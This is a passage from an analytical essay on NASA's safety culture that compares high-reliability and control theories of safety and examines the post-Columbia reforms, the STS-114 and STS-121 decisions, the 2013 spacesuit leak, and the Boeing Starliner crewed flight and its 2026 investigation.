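The comparison with California is weaker than it looks. Four Thiokol managers voted to launch Challenger after engineers had argued against it, whereas Boin and van Eeten write that the engineers themselves voted to launch despite their worries. The problem that night was therefore partly who had the power to decide. In California, a shift manager attributed one narrow escape to "sheer stroke of luck". If the grid had collapsed, investigators might have blamed the operators for the same illegal calls.

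### La Porte on what culture explains

Todd La Porte, one of the theory's founders, was wary of the word "culture", which the board had used freely. *NASA Cultures* summarizes a chapter in which he calls organizational culture a "slippery concept" whose meaning is often unclear in practice. He uses the term for the norms, shared perceptions and informal traditions of the people who operate or oversee a hazardous system.

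Culture in this sense can explain why people who mean well keep making the same kind of decision. La Porte thinks a culture of reliability includes an unusual willingness to reward people for finding and reporting errors, without blaming anyone. He also thinks organizations need outside "watchers", such as congressional committees and investigating boards, to sustain that culture. He doesn't want safety to become an obsession, because NASA fails in its mission if the Shuttle never launches, just as it does if the Shuttle crashes.

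But knowing an organization's culture doesn't help much in predicting which problems it will mishandle. NASA grounded the Shuttle over cracked metal but kept flying it with foam damage, under the same culture and often the same managers. Many people at NASA told Vaughan that the board had faulted the culture of the whole agency, including parts that were working well.

Some of what went wrong was also a lack of skill, which an organization can have even if it encourages everyone to speak up. Boeing's engineers used a computer model called Crater to predict what the foam had done to Columbia. The model was unsuitable for the job, and the engineers were not qualified enough to use it. Vaughan traces part of the problem to Boeing's relocation of its staff, during which NASA lost track of how many people had left. The historian Alexander Brown adds that computers had made it harder for engineers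 to see how such calculations worked, and that engineering schools had moved away from teaching design.

La Porte also admits that little is known about how to sustain a culture of reliability for decades or generations, as expeditions to the Moon and Mars would require. He argues that NASA would have to convince Congress and the public that it will keep its commitments far into the future, which he calls institutional constancy. NASA can influence its reputation, but it cannot guarantee that future Congresses will fund the expeditions.

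### Reliable and unsafe

Leveson's objection applies to organizations well beyond NASA. Engineers define reliability as the probability that something does what its specification requires, over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. As Leveson and colleagues point out, a chemical plant can be reliable but unsafe if it meets its production targets every day while poisoning the people who live nearby. The reverse is also possible, since a plant that is never built is perfectly safe but produces nothing.

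The same distinction applies to people. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, observe that the operators at Three Mile Island helped to cause the accident by following their training. Elsewhere, operators have prevented accidents by ignoring procedures that were unsafe in the circumstances. High-reliability theorists praise these operators as reliable, but in engineering terms they were unreliable and safe. The distinction matters because a program under schedule pressure can become very reliable at launching on time by issuing waivers.

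This paper restates the 2009 article's argument, with more about the Shuttle. It dates from the year of the Shuttle's last flight, so it does not assess NASA's later spacecraft.

In both papers, the engineers argue that the classic high-reliability organizations had an easier job than the theory implies. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far apart, which usually leaves time to correct a mistake before two planes meet. In Perrow's terms, the system is loosely coupled, so its good record supports his theory instead of refuting it. Dulac and colleagues add that carrier landings have a fairly high accident rate compared with many other hazardous activities. They are dangerous mostly because landing a jet on a ship is difficult. On the Shuttle, by contrast, the engineering itself was uncertain, and after two decades NASA still did not fully understand why foam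 came off the tank.

Leveson and colleagues found only one organization that had clearly put safety ahead of everything else, the Navy's SUBSAFE program, which was one of the board's own models. In 45 years, no submarine in the program had been lost because its hull let in water. But SUBSAFE deals only with flooding, and a flooded submarine cannot carry out its mission, so the program rarely has to choose between safety and the mission. The Navy also has no competitors to put it out of business, and its failures attract less public attention than NASA's. Leveson and colleagues think other organizations can learn from SUBSAFE but doubt it could be copied without significant changes.

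These critics are less fair when they accuse the Berkeley researchers, as the board's report had, of believing that reliable parts add up to a safe system. The researchers did not hold that view, and La Porte did not treat safety as an absolute priority. The critics' stronger objection is that the researchers said little about organizations that must act before they understand their technology.

### Safety as a control problem

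Leveson's alternative is to treat safety as a problem of control. Engineers first state what must never happen, such as a Mars lander shutting off its engines before it reaches the ground, and call these limits safety constraints. Then they identify everyone and everything that helps enforce each constraint, from valves and software up to the program's managers and Congress. Each level sends instructions down and needs accurate reports back.

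The person or computer controlling a system acts on a model of the system's state. Many accidents happen because that model is wrong and nothing corrects it. Columbia's managers believed that foam damage was a maintenance issue, and they turned down the request for pictures, the information most likely to change their minds.

Dulac and colleagues give another example from Walkerton, Ontario, where contaminated drinking water made 2,400 people ill and killed seven. The province had closed a government testing laboratory, and the private laboratories that took over had no duty to report bacteria in the water to the responsible ministries. A laboratory could do every test correctly and officials would still not learn that the water was dangerous. More reliable laboratories would not have solved this problem, but a duty to report might have.

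The method also explains how safety protections can weaken without anyone deciding to accept more risk. When a program meets its launch schedule, the politicians who oversee it expect more launches. Managers cut safety work to keep up, and because usually nothing bad happens for years, the cuts look harmless and managers make more of them. Dulac and colleagues suggest that someone outside the program should enforce the safety standards, so that managers cannot weaken them to save time or money.

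Leveson's group applied a computer model of this kind to NASA's plans for returning to the Moon. In the model, rushing development improved the schedule by less than 2 percent, because hurried work had to be redone, and it made the design much less safe. Emphasizing safety early improved both the schedule and the budget. If this is right, safety and schedule conflict less than managers think. But the result depends on the modelers' assumptions about how much rework haste creates, and nobody has tested it by running a real program both ways.

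The control approach also depends on someone identifying the right constraints. Thiokol's 53°F minimum for the O-rings was such a constraint, but the engineers proposed it only on the night before Challenger's launch. Leveson's method would have given Thiokol a better reason to test cold joints years earlier, but nobody could have used it that evening to decide which doubts to act on with the data they had.

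### The pressures that reform left in place

Vaughan's main concern was that NASA would have to maintain any standard it adopted under outside pressure. In 2005 she examined why the reforms after Challenger had failed to prevent the Columbia accident. NASA had done much of what the Rogers Commission asked. It moved control of the Shuttle from Houston to headquarters, as in Apollo, and gave astronauts a part in the final decision to launch. It also let working engineers take part in the whole flight readiness review, when previously they had attended only its lower levels.

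Then Congress and the White House gave NASA a space station to build, which brought back the pressure to fly on time. NASA's budget rose after the Challenger accident and later fell. Daniel Goldin, who became administrator in 1992, called for projects that were "faster, better, cheaper", and NASA again cut its safety staff and handed more of their work to contractors. Many people at NASA still believed the agency had changed so much that Challenger had nothing to do with Columbia.

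Vaughan acknowledges that she cannot say how many accidents the reforms prevented, because people notice only the one that happened. She also says she cannot separate the effects of outside pressure from those of the ordinary tendency to forget old lessons as daily work takes over.

Vaughan saw NASA making a similar mistake after Columbia. On December 16, 2003, the agency asked for bids to analyze and fix its culture, with proposals due on January 6, a deadline it later extended by ten days. The contractor had to deliver data within six months and a transformed culture within three years. The winner, Behavioral Science Technology, surveyed NASA's staff, and 40 percent replied. It recommended training managers to listen and encouraging engineers to speak up. Vaughan thought this was sensible, but it did not change the schedule or the distribution of power.

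After one of her talks at headquarters, two administrators told her they had noticed that before each accident, an engineer had pressed hard to prevent it and then backed down when managers objected. They asked why it would not be enough to replace those engineers.

NASA should reform itself even if Vaughan's argument is right. Pictures might have shown Columbia's managers the hole in the wing, which a larger budget would not have done. But her argument means that a reform is fragile if it depends on NASA's leaders funding it even when money is short.

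### A track record or a way of working

Defenders of the board's standard can point out that Naval Reactors, another of its models, has kept developing new reactors since the first nuclear submarine, the Nautilus, so an organization can encourage dissent and insist on strict technical requirements while its technology is still changing. But the Navy ran a prototype of the Nautilus's reactor on land before the submarine went to sea, and NASA could not put a whole Shuttle through launch and reentry on the ground. The Navy's example is therefore better evidence for testing new designs thoroughly than for flying people on vehicles that engineers cannot test that way.

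A stronger reply is that the most important habits do not need a mature technology. Before both accidents, NASA could have learned much more from tests and pictures that its own people had asked for. Dissent and tests of strange results are probably worth more when a vehicle is new, because there is more left to discover. Despite their criticism, Dulac and colleagues think other organizations can and should copy many aspects of the carriers' safety culture.

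Other habits, such as letting the most junior sailor stop a landing, depend more on circumstances. Local initiative can be dangerous when decisions affect one another in ways nobody can see. Leveson and colleagues describe the Zeebrugge ferry accident, in which the people responsible for the ship's design, the harbor, the cargo and the timetable each made choices that may have seemed reasonable to them but together led to the disaster. With more than 3,000 waivers in force, NASA also could not investigate every oddity at once, however good its habits were.

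Much of the dispute is about whether "high reliability" describes an organization's record or the way it works. Karlene Roberts defined it by the record in 1990. Under her definition, an organization is highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any organization still in business could pass this test by choosing what to count. If each flight counts as one chance to fail, however, NASA could not pass, because the Shuttle averaged 4.5 flights a year and would have needed more than 2,000 years to fly 10,000 times. By this definition, Boin and Schulman are plainly right.

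Weick and Sutcliffe's five habits, on the other hand, describe a way of working, and NASA could adopt most of them immediately. The board switched between the two meanings when it cited the Navy's long record without a reactor accident to recommend the Navy's practices, as if NASA could expect similar results from them.

The board's standard is easier to defend as a way of working, but meeting it would then guarantee less. NASA could adopt every recommended practice and still lose a crew, because it would still be flying vehicles it did not fully understand. It could also ignore those practices and fly for years without losing a crew, as it did before both accidents. Assessors would therefore have to judge NASA by how it handled particular doubts and anomalies, preferably before anyone knew how the flight would end.

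## NASA's reforms after Columbia, 2003–2020

After Columbia, NASA changed who could approve waivers, how managers ran missions in orbit and how engineers could appeal decisions. It also appointed an outside panel, the Return to Flight Task Group, to check its progress before the Shuttle flew again. Three later episodes show how NASA handled safety concerns under the new arrangements: the foam shed by Discovery's fuel tank in July 2005, a disputed launch a year later, and a spacesuit that leaked water into an astronaut's helmet in 2013.

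### Engineers outside the program

NASA announced its Engineering and Safety Center in July 2003, before the Columbia board had reported. The center borrows specialists from across the agency and has its own money for tests, so a program manager cannot block a test by refusing to fund it. Any employee can ask the center to look into a problem. But the center only gives advice, which programs can ignore.

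Early on, the Shuttle program was building more than 20 computer models to predict, among other things, what foam and ice would do to the vehicle. Ralph Roe, director of the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, formally asked for a pause to evaluate them. According to the *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005), the program ignored him. The center later reviewed the models, but it mainly checked whether the output of one could feed into the next and did not work out how their errors would add up.

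The independent technical authority had the power that the center lacked. NASA's chief engineer, who answered to no program, took over approving waivers and delegated the job to "technical warrant holders", each supposed to be among the agency's best experts in a subject. A warrant holder owned the standards in that subject and could change or waive them. The Return to Flight Task Group (2005) thought this was what the Columbia board had wanted. It also found strong resistance from some safety officials, who felt they were losing authority, and from the field centers, which argued that they could manage technical authority better than headquarters.

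The centers largely got their way. Michael Griffin became NASA's administrator in April 2005, and around 2006 the agency replaced the warrant holders with technical authorities based at the centers. The administrator now delegated authority through the chief engineer to each center's director, who delegated it to senior engineers assigned to each program. Safety and crew health had similar lines of authority. A program manager still accepted the risk, but the technical authorities had to formally agree that it was acceptable, and the astronauts or their representatives had to consent to any risk to the crew.

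This arrangement closely resembles Apollo's, in which engineers worked for a project manager but belonged to a separate department. It keeps the engineers close to the hardware. But a center director usually wants a big program to keep providing work for the center, so these engineers are less independent than they would have been under the headquarters-funded authority the board had asked for.

The board had recommended putting all Shuttle safety staff under headquarters. NASA openly declined because it wanted center directors to keep some responsibility for safety. It did plan to reduce the share of Shuttle safety funding that Shuttle managers controlled, from about 99 percent to about 70 percent.

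The Mission Management Team, which had turned down the requests for pictures of Columbia's wing, got new training and better facilities. Its members practiced in more than ten face-to-face simulations, some involving a damaged Shuttle whose crew had to shelter on the space station. The Task Group thought this had revived the team but warned that its skills could fade again.

In 2007, NASA also issued management requirements under which an engineer who disagreed with a decision could support it anyway or file a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, both sides wrote down the facts they agreed on and their reasons for differing, then took the dispute to the next level of management and, if necessary, to the administrator. In a set of NASA slides titled *NASA Safety Cultural Improvements*, J. D. Wetherbee told leaders to ask for dissent, because people are usually reluctant to volunteer it.

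### The 2004 culture survey

NASA hired the consulting firm Behavioral Science Technology (BST) in February 2004. Government Executive's *Culture crash* (2004) reported that the contract was worth up to $10 million over five years and gave BST 30 days to produce a first plan. BST invited all NASA employees and the staff of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California to fill in an anonymous online questionnaire. It did not invite the other contractors, who did most of the work on the Shuttle.

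BST's *Assessment and Plan for Organizational Culture Change at NASA* (2004) reports that 45.2 percent of NASA's own employees replied to the survey, slightly more than Vaughan later reported. Response rates ranged from 55 percent at Johnson Space Center to under 25 percent at Goddard Space Flight Center.

The main questions covered eleven subjects, including whether supervisors were fair, whether workers would speak up to one another, and whether they felt comfortable raising safety concerns with a supervisor. BST compared the answers with those from 222 other organizations. NASA scored above the 90th percentile for workers' willingness to approach one another about safety. Its lowest scores were for whether employees felt the organization cared about them (46th percentile) and for communicating safety concerns upward (62nd). Senior people also answered more favorably. On a five-point scale,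 executives rated management's credibility at 3.79, while ordinary staff rated it at 3.28.

A year after the Columbia accident, the Shuttle and space station programs had the highest safety climate scores of the 18 programs BST compared in its survey. BST used "climate" for current attitudes, which often improve quickly after an accident, and "culture" for deeper habits, which may not change at all. The high scores could therefore reflect a lasting improvement or just the attention that followed the accident. NASA had not surveyed culture across the whole agency in many years, so it had no good earlier scores for comparison.

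A questionnaire may also miss the people who are most afraid to speak. The 2.6 percent of respondents who would not name their unit gave lower scores on every subject, and BST suspected that others with similar fears had not replied at all. To check for bias, it compared early replies with late ones and found little difference, but this could not show what people who never replied thought. BST also interviewed more than 120 people. Some described what stopped people from speaking up only after their colleagues had left the room, or in written notes. I would give these accounts more weight than the scores.

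The comparison with other organizations was also limited because it included manufacturers and construction firms, whose main safety problem is workplace injuries. BST itself pointed out that fixing an ordinary workplace hazard is less likely to disrupt a program's schedule and budget than fixing a spacecraft.

SpaceRef's *People Is Hard NASA Seeks to Fix Itself* reported that BST would coach managers, starting with the administrator, Sean O'Keefe. James Jennings, a senior NASA official, warned in Government Executive's *Earth to Managers* (2004) that "if we can't change the people, we'll change out the people." In August 2004, BST reported better discussion of safety at four major sites, though the effort had not yet reached six others or the contractors.

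*Perceptions clash on NASA's safety culture* (ISHN, 2004) reports that in December the astronaut John Young asked about 100 people in the astronaut office whether NASA had changed its culture, and nobody raised a hand. A public show of hands is a poor survey, but BST was not neutral either, since *Testimony Submitted to the Senate Employment and Workplace Safety Subcommittee* (Krause, Stricoff and Bianco, 2008) listed NASA among the firm's success stories. No one could tell from the scores or the show of hands how managers would treat the next engineer who raised a concern.

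### Twelve recommendations out of fifteen

The Task Group concluded in June 2005 that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations that the Columbia board wanted carried out before the next flight. NASA had added cameras, arranged to get pictures from the government's intelligence satellites, and built a long boom with sensors to scan the Shuttle's wings in orbit.

The count of twelve out of fifteen recommendations met overstates NASA's progress, because the three failures concerned the danger that had destroyed Columbia. NASA had not stopped the tank from shedding debris, had not made the orbiter tough enough to survive it, and had no repair method that the panel trusted, though the panel was closely divided on repair. The panel warned that the tank would always shed debris, "perhaps even pieces large enough to do critical damage to the Orbiter".

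Part of the trouble was that NASA modified the tanks before it knew how strong an impact the wing could survive. It had told the tank's engineers to prevent any impact above 1,500 foot-pounds, a figure from models that nobody had verified. Tests later showed that the front edge of the wing could not reliably survive such an impact.

The board had asked only for a plan to reorganize NASA before the next flight, and the panel chose not to assess culture. Harwood (2005), in *Task group panelists blast space shuttle management*, reports that seven of the panel's 26 members wrote their own long statement about NASA's leadership. The seven found that NASA had moved the launch date 14 times after the accident. The date was often only a few months away, so engineers picked whatever they could finish soonest, including a tile repair material that nobody thought was the best choice. Several engineers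 told the panel they would have worked very differently had they known the Shuttle would be grounded for two years.

Crippen and six colleagues also described a February 2005 meeting at which a senior program manager said that "Items don't have to be certified to fly", and nobody objected. According to one entry in the program's list of remaining risks, NASA had no numerical way to show that a change to the tank had reduced foam loss. The entire reason given for accepting the risk was "Acceptable Risk". The group wrote of dissent that "More people were talking, but not many more were listening."

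Others on the panel were more positive. Richard Covey, who chaired it with Thomas Stafford, told Kestenbaum (2005) that NASA was accepting risk appropriately and had to fly to learn some things. Both chairmen also thought the Shuttle was safer than in 2003, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Seen as Improving but With a Ways to Go*. They may well have been right, but the minority argued that NASA had never estimated how dangerous the old tank was, so it could not say how much the new one had improved.

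The seven task force members said they had written their observations before the launch. William Readdy, who had led NASA's return-to-flight effort, complained that the statement had been rewritten after liftoff, according to Government Executive's *Task force members rap NASA effort to return shuttle to flight* (2005). Griffin had the statement attached to the report anyway, without endorsing it.

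### Discovery's foam, July 2005

One of the minority's examples was that the program had justified flying with possible ice damage near the doors on the orbiter's underside because earlier flights had suffered no serious damage there. Ice falling from the tank was also a known hazard, but managers did not treat it as potentially critical until Griffin intervened. He made them add a heater, which delayed the launch to July. That was a good decision, but a system isn't working very well if the head of the agency has to notice a hazard at a technical review.

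Discovery launched on mission STS-114 on July 26, 2005. About two minutes later, a piece of foam weighing roughly a pound came off a long ramp on the tank and missed the orbiter. NASA had redesigned the part of the tank that shed foam during Columbia's 2003 launch but had left this ramp alone. Engineers had considered removing the ramp, but it had seldom lost foam, and they weren't sure how the pipes and cables it shielded would behave in the airflow.

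Before launch, the Task Group had warned NASA about the general danger of large debris, and the warning was heard and recorded. The program responded with a written case for accepting the risk, and Griffin, who had the final say, approved the launch. For this ramp, the case still relied partly on past flights, as it had before Columbia.

NASA behaved much better once Discovery was in orbit. It suspended further launches the day after liftoff, and the program manager, Bill Parsons, said publicly that NASA had been wrong about the ramp. Pictures showed two strips of filler sticking out between the tiles on Discovery's belly, and engineers could not say with confidence how much extra heating they would cause during reentry. Managers sent an astronaut, Stephen Robinson, to pull the strips out by hand, without first demanding proof of danger as they had in 2003.

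### The vote on STS-121, June 2006

By the next flight, STS-121, NASA had removed the long ramp. But the tank still had more than 30 smaller foam ramps, which kept ice from forming on its brackets and could also break off. At the flight readiness review in June 2006, the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, voted not to launch until NASA had redesigned the smaller ramps.

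Griffin decided to fly. He argued that if foam damaged Discovery, the crew could wait on the space station for a rescue, so he was risking a vehicle and probably the Shuttle program, but not seven lives. He also thought a long delay would create worse schedule pressure later, because the remaining flights would have to fit into less time before the Shuttle's retirement in 2010. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their objections on the flight certificate and signed it. They did not appeal, because they agreed that the crew could get home. They said in a joint statement that NASA was accepting the risk "with its eyes wide open".

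The 2006 decision is the best evidence among the three episodes that the reforms worked. The person making it heard the objections directly, answered them, and took responsibility in public, whereas the officials who approved Challenger's launch in 1986 did not know that engineers had objected. The dissenters in 2006 held positions independent of the program and didn't need its permission to vote no.

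However, Griffin's answer relied on a rescue plan that NASA had never used, and it offered no help if debris caused a disaster during the climb to orbit. He also acknowledged that the schedule was one of his reasons. Arguing about the schedule openly is better than pretending it doesn't matter, but the 2010 deadline was the kind of outside pressure that Vaughan had said reform would leave in place.

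Discovery flew in July without serious damage, but one safe flight doesn't settle who was right.

Before the launch, Johnson Space Center removed Charles Camarda, who had flown on STS-114, as head of engineering and moved him to the Engineering and Safety Center. Camarda told colleagues that he had lost the job after refusing to give up his place on the Mission Management Team. Outsiders can't easily tell how much his technical views contributed to the decision. But other engineers at Johnson would have noticed his removal, and it may have weakened their trust in the new rules.

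### Water in a helmet, July 2013

On July 16, 2013, the Italian astronaut Luca Parmitano was about 44 minutes into a spacewalk outside the space station when he felt water at the back of his head. Flight controllers took another 23 minutes to end the spacewalk. By the time he got back inside, water had covered his eyes and nose, and he could have drowned. A clogged part in the suit had let cooling water into the air supply.

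The same suit had leaked a week earlier. The astronauts and controllers blamed a drink bag, and NASA sent the suit out again without testing that explanation. NASA's investigators reported in February 2014 that people working on the station had come to regard small amounts of water in a helmet as normal. Controllers also saw formally reporting an anomaly as a lot of work, and the program was under pressure to save astronauts' time for research. The investigators concluded that properly investigating the first leak could have prevented the second.

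The team thought it had found a harmless cause for the leak, and nobody seems to have pressed a different explanation. No dissent was ignored, and nobody knowingly accepted the risk. Technical authorities and appeal rules are meant for disagreements, so they did little good when everyone accepted the same wrong answer. A rule that someone must test the explanation for a leak before the suit is used on another spacewalk would have helped more.

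NASA suspended routine spacewalks after the leak, then added an absorbent pad to the helmet and an emergency breathing tube. In January 2016, controllers ended another spacewalk early when Tim Kopra reported a small amount of water in his helmet. NASA had learned to take water in a helmet seriously, but this doesn't show how it would treat other anomalies that people had got used to.

### Why the last 22 flights came home

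The Shuttle flew 22 more missions from July 2005 to July 2011 and brought every crew home. This is weak evidence that the reforms worked, because at the loss rate of its first 113 flights, the Shuttle would have had about a 68 percent chance of completing 22 more without a loss.

Flying less often probably helped a good deal. Before the accident the Shuttle averaged about 5.2 flights a year, and at that pace it would have flown about 44 times between February 2003 and July 2011. At the old loss rate, the chance of completing all 44 flights safely would have been about 46 percent, compared with 68 percent for the half as many it actually flew. It flew less because of the long grounding, the later delays and the decision to retire it.

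The changes to the tank also deserve some of the credit, because they removed two large sources of foam. Inspection in orbit mattered mainly because it let engineers measure damage instead of arguing about it. In August 2007, cameras showed a gouge about three and a half inches long in the tiles on Endeavour's belly. Engineers measured it, tested copies of the damage under heat, and concluded that the Shuttle could land without a repair, and it did.

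The rescue and repair plans cannot explain why the 22 Shuttle flights after Columbia landed safely, because no crew had to take refuge on the station or patch a hole in the front edge of a wing. The astronauts who repaired the Hubble Space Telescope in 2009 were too far from the station to reach it, so NASA kept a second Shuttle ready on another launch pad, but didn't need it. The plans did reduce the risk to crews, and without them Griffin's decision in 2006 would have been much harder to defend.

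The reorganization therefore deserves a modest share of the credit for the 22 landings. NASA could have bought cameras and changed the tank without creating a single technical authority, and the Columbia board had recommended the hardware changes separately. Better managers probably made better use of the pictures, as they did with the filler strips on Discovery. I think the open vote before STS-121 is stronger evidence for the new structure than all 22 landings. But the helmet leak shows that NASA could still miss a warning under it.

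## Boeing's Starliner, 2014–2026

After the Shuttle retired in 2011, NASA had no vehicle of its own for taking astronauts to the space station, so it paid two companies to each build one. Boeing's Starliner carried its first crew in June 2024 and was briefly not fully controllable as it approached the station. NASA brought the capsule home empty that September, and its two astronauts waited for a SpaceX flight. Many people took the decision to return Starliner empty as evidence that NASA had learned from the loss of Columbia. In February 2026, NASA released an investigation report that gave a much less flattering account of how the agency had reached that decision.

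### Two companies, two fixed prices

Under the Commercial Crew Program, NASA set the safety requirements, and the companies designed, built and owned the vehicles. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) puts the 2014 contracts at $4.2 billion for Boeing and $2.6 billion for SpaceX. NASA wanted two different spacecraft so it could keep flying if one was delayed or grounded.

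Under a fixed-price contract, the company pays for most delays and mistakes, which protects taxpayers. Boeing had lost about $2 billion on Starliner by early 2026, Joey Roulette of Reuters reported. But a contractor that is losing money has a reason to avoid extra tests and may eventually leave the program.

NASA also chose to monitor Starliner's engineering less closely. Its managers distinguish between oversight (directing and approving a contractor's work) and insight (seeing enough of the work to judge it). Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in December 2025, concluded that the agency had applied the two inconsistently and had never learned enough about Starliner to certify it with confidence. NASA's dependence on contractors, which McCurdy had worried about since the 1980s, had become agency policy in the Starliner program.

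But the contracts can't be the whole explanation. SpaceX worked under the same arrangement, and by February 2026 its Dragon capsule had carried at least 13 crews for NASA without a mission failure. This suggests that when NASA checks less of the work, more depends on how good the contractor is. The record is too short to prove the arrangement is safe, since 13 flights without a loss rule out only loss rates above about 21 percent.

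### What the uncrewed flights left unexplained

Starliner first flew, without a crew, in December 2019. An error in its mission clock made the capsule fire its thrusters at the wrong time, and it used so much fuel that it could not reach the station. A joint NASA and Boeing review found two coding errors, an unexpected loss of communications and organizational problems at Boeing. Ten thrusters had also failed, according to a history of the program in NASASpaceflight (2026).

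Boeing was ready to try again in August 2021, but 13 of the 24 oxidizer valves in the service module stuck closed before launch. The service module sits behind the capsule, holds the thrusters that steer Starliner in orbit, and detaches before reentry. Boeing replaced the module, and Starliner reached the station in May 2022, though three thrusters failed on that flight.

NASA and Boeing had thruster failures on both flights and no good explanation for them. Isaacman later wrote that the investigations had often stopped at the immediate cause or accepted an anomaly as unexplained, and that in some cases the diagnosis was wrong. According to New Space Economy's unsigned summary of the investigators' report, engineers mistook some real failures for faulty sensors because the thrusters could fire for as little as five milliseconds, but Starliner recorded their pressure at much longer intervals.

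Tests before the 2019 flight had also shown that the thrusters might get hotter than their qualified limits, according to The Space Review's *We failed them*. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the question. This looks a lot like normalization of deviance. The thrusters had failed twice, Starliner had come home both times, and nobody had properly tested the thrusters under the conditions they would face.

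In the five years before the crewed flight, the program spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date, which made a long test harder to start. Isaacman counted more than thirty scheduled launch attempts and blamed them for pressure and "decision fatigue". In 2005, some members of the Return to Flight Task Group had described the same problem among engineers, who kept choosing whatever they could finish before the next launch date.

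### The approach to the station, June 6, 2024

Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, experienced test pilots, launched on June 5, 2024, for a mission of eight to 14 days. Starliner uses pressurized helium to push propellant into its thrusters, and some helium had leaked before launch. In orbit, the leaks spread to seven of the service module's eight manifolds, or pipes, that distribute the gas, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026).

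The next day, as the capsule approached the station, five of the service module's thrusters failed. Starliner could no longer move forward and had only weak control over where its nose pointed. Wilmore flew it by hand while ground controllers test-fired the failed thrusters one at a time. They recovered four, and Starliner docked.

The investigators thought docking was the right choice, because backing away to try again or heading straight for Earth might have damaged the thrusters further. Isaacman praised the controllers and crew for challenging the flight rules, improvisation that Weick and Sutcliffe would call resilience. He said the mission could have ended very differently if the thrusters had not started working again.

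### The argument over the return

NASA and Boeing spent the summer firing Starliner's thrusters in orbit and testing similar ones at White Sands in New Mexico. The ground tests pointed to the Teflon seals, called poppets, that open and close the oxidizer valves. When a thruster got hot and fired repeatedly, its seal swelled into the flow, so less oxidizer got through. Some of the oxidizer also boiled before it reached the thruster. The helium leaks had a separate cause. The leaking seals were made of a material that oxidizer vapor damages.

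These results helped to explain the failures, but they didn't settle whether Starliner could bring the crew home. Nobody could take apart the thrusters in orbit to inspect their seals. Boeing argued that most of the thrusters had worked in the latest test firings and that the capsule was safe for its crew. NASA's engineers could not predict with confidence how the thrusters would behave during the maneuvers needed to leave orbit, which would heat them again.

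NASA's leaders held a formal review on August 24, and every NASA organization responsible for the mission voted to bring Starliner back without its crew. Boeing would have let the astronauts ride in it. Wilmore and Williams would stay on the station until early 2025 and go home with the crew of the next Dragon, which would launch with two empty seats.

Bill Nelson, then NASA's administrator, contrasted the decision with the Shuttle accidents. In 1986 and 2003, engineers with serious doubts had lost the argument because they could not prove the danger. In 2024 NASA decided not to use Starliner's thrusters with a crew aboard because it accepted that it did not understand them well enough. It had asked for more data, whereas Columbia's managers had turned down requests for pictures of possible damage. Engineers and safety officers from outside the program took part in the decision, as the Columbia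 board had wanted, and NASA publicly overruled Boeing, a major contractor.

The decision also met the standard suggested by Boin and van Eeten's work, which was to weigh an unproven doubt against the disruption of acting on it. Waiting for a Dragon kept the astronauts in space about six months longer than returning in Starliner would have, and took two seats from other people, but that disruption was small compared with the risk that Starliner might kill them. NASA could be cautious because it had a second spacecraft. It had no such alternative later that year, when it decided what to do about the heat shield of its Orion capsule.

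Starliner landed safely at White Sands on the night of September 6. Steve Stich, who managed the Commercial Crew Program, said two service module thrusters had run hotter than expected but kept working. According to The Space Review, NASA had switched off the software that shuts down malfunctioning thrusters, and Stich didn't know right away whether the software would have shut down these two.

A crew would have survived the landing, but one safe landing is very weak evidence that Boeing had been right. A thruster on the capsule itself, of a different design from those in dispute, failed during the descent. Stich said at the time that a backup had compensated for the failure. The investigators later wrote that losing that backup "would have resulted in a loss of crew".

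### The investigation

NASA appointed an independent Program Investigation Team in February 2025. The team finished its report that November, and NASA released a partly redacted version on February 19, 2026. The report has 311 pages and 61 recommendations. Isaacman presented it at a news conference called on less than two hours' notice. He told his staff that the most troubling failure was in "decision-making and leadership", not hardware.

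He had flown twice on Dragon and had long criticized Boeing, so he was not a neutral judge. But the team had finished its work before he took office, and he put much of the blame on his own agency. He wrote that NASA had managed the contract, accepted the vehicle and launched the crew.

The team examined the thruster failures, the helium leaks and the capsule thruster that failed during the return, and also concluded that Starliner lacked the required backup for the engine firing that brings it out of orbit. New Space Economy reports that this flaw dated from early in development, that nobody noticed it until the reviews before the crewed flight, and that NASA then gave permission to fly anyway, which the Shuttle program would have called a waiver.

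The team traced the thruster trouble to poor qualification, the testing meant to show that a part will work in real flight conditions. New Space Economy says engineers had cooled the thrusters between ground tests to save time. In space, without that cooling, heat builds up when several thrusters fire in quick succession. If this is right, the tests had prevented the heat buildup that made the seals swell. Aerospace America noted that the root cause of the thruster failures was still unknown when the report came out.

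The team named three root causes, all organizational. NASA had taken a hands-off approach and knew too little about the vehicle. Boeing's thrusters ended up working outside their limits because the company had done too little systems engineering, which Mueller had made the field centers adopt for Apollo. And the Commercial Crew Program wanted two successful providers so much that it accepted more risk to keep Boeing as one.

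Witnesses often told the team that the program's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. NASA had also wanted two companies so that it would not depend on one. According to Roulette, officials worried that Boeing might pull out, which made them reluctant to challenge its interpretation of the data.

#### How the meetings went

The team interviewed 66 people, from senior managers to working engineers. Many described that summer's meetings as hostile. People yelled, and one participant described the meetings as "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in". Several brought up the bad behavior without being asked. The meetings had no published agenda, so staff felt they had to attend every one in case the decision about how to bring the crew home was made there. Technical teams said this left them too little time to study the data.

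Some interviewees thought NASA had to show that Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. Thiokol's engineers in 1986 and Columbia's in 2003 had also had to prove there was a danger. Others thought people at Boeing and in the program were lobbying for the vehicle, and one compared opposing them to "pushing a rock uphill". After Columbia, NASA had adopted rules for appealing a disagreement up to the administrator, but one official said the teams had no clear way to resolve conflicts between them.

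These accounts come from people who took part in a bitter dispute, and interviews tend to bring out the worst moments. The team also found that crew safety remained the main subject of discussion throughout. Shouting may even be an improvement on Challenger and Columbia, when senior managers asked whether anyone disagreed and nobody spoke. The lack of time and of a clear procedure was probably more dangerous than the rudeness, because it affected how well people understood the thrusters.

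#### The mishap nobody declared

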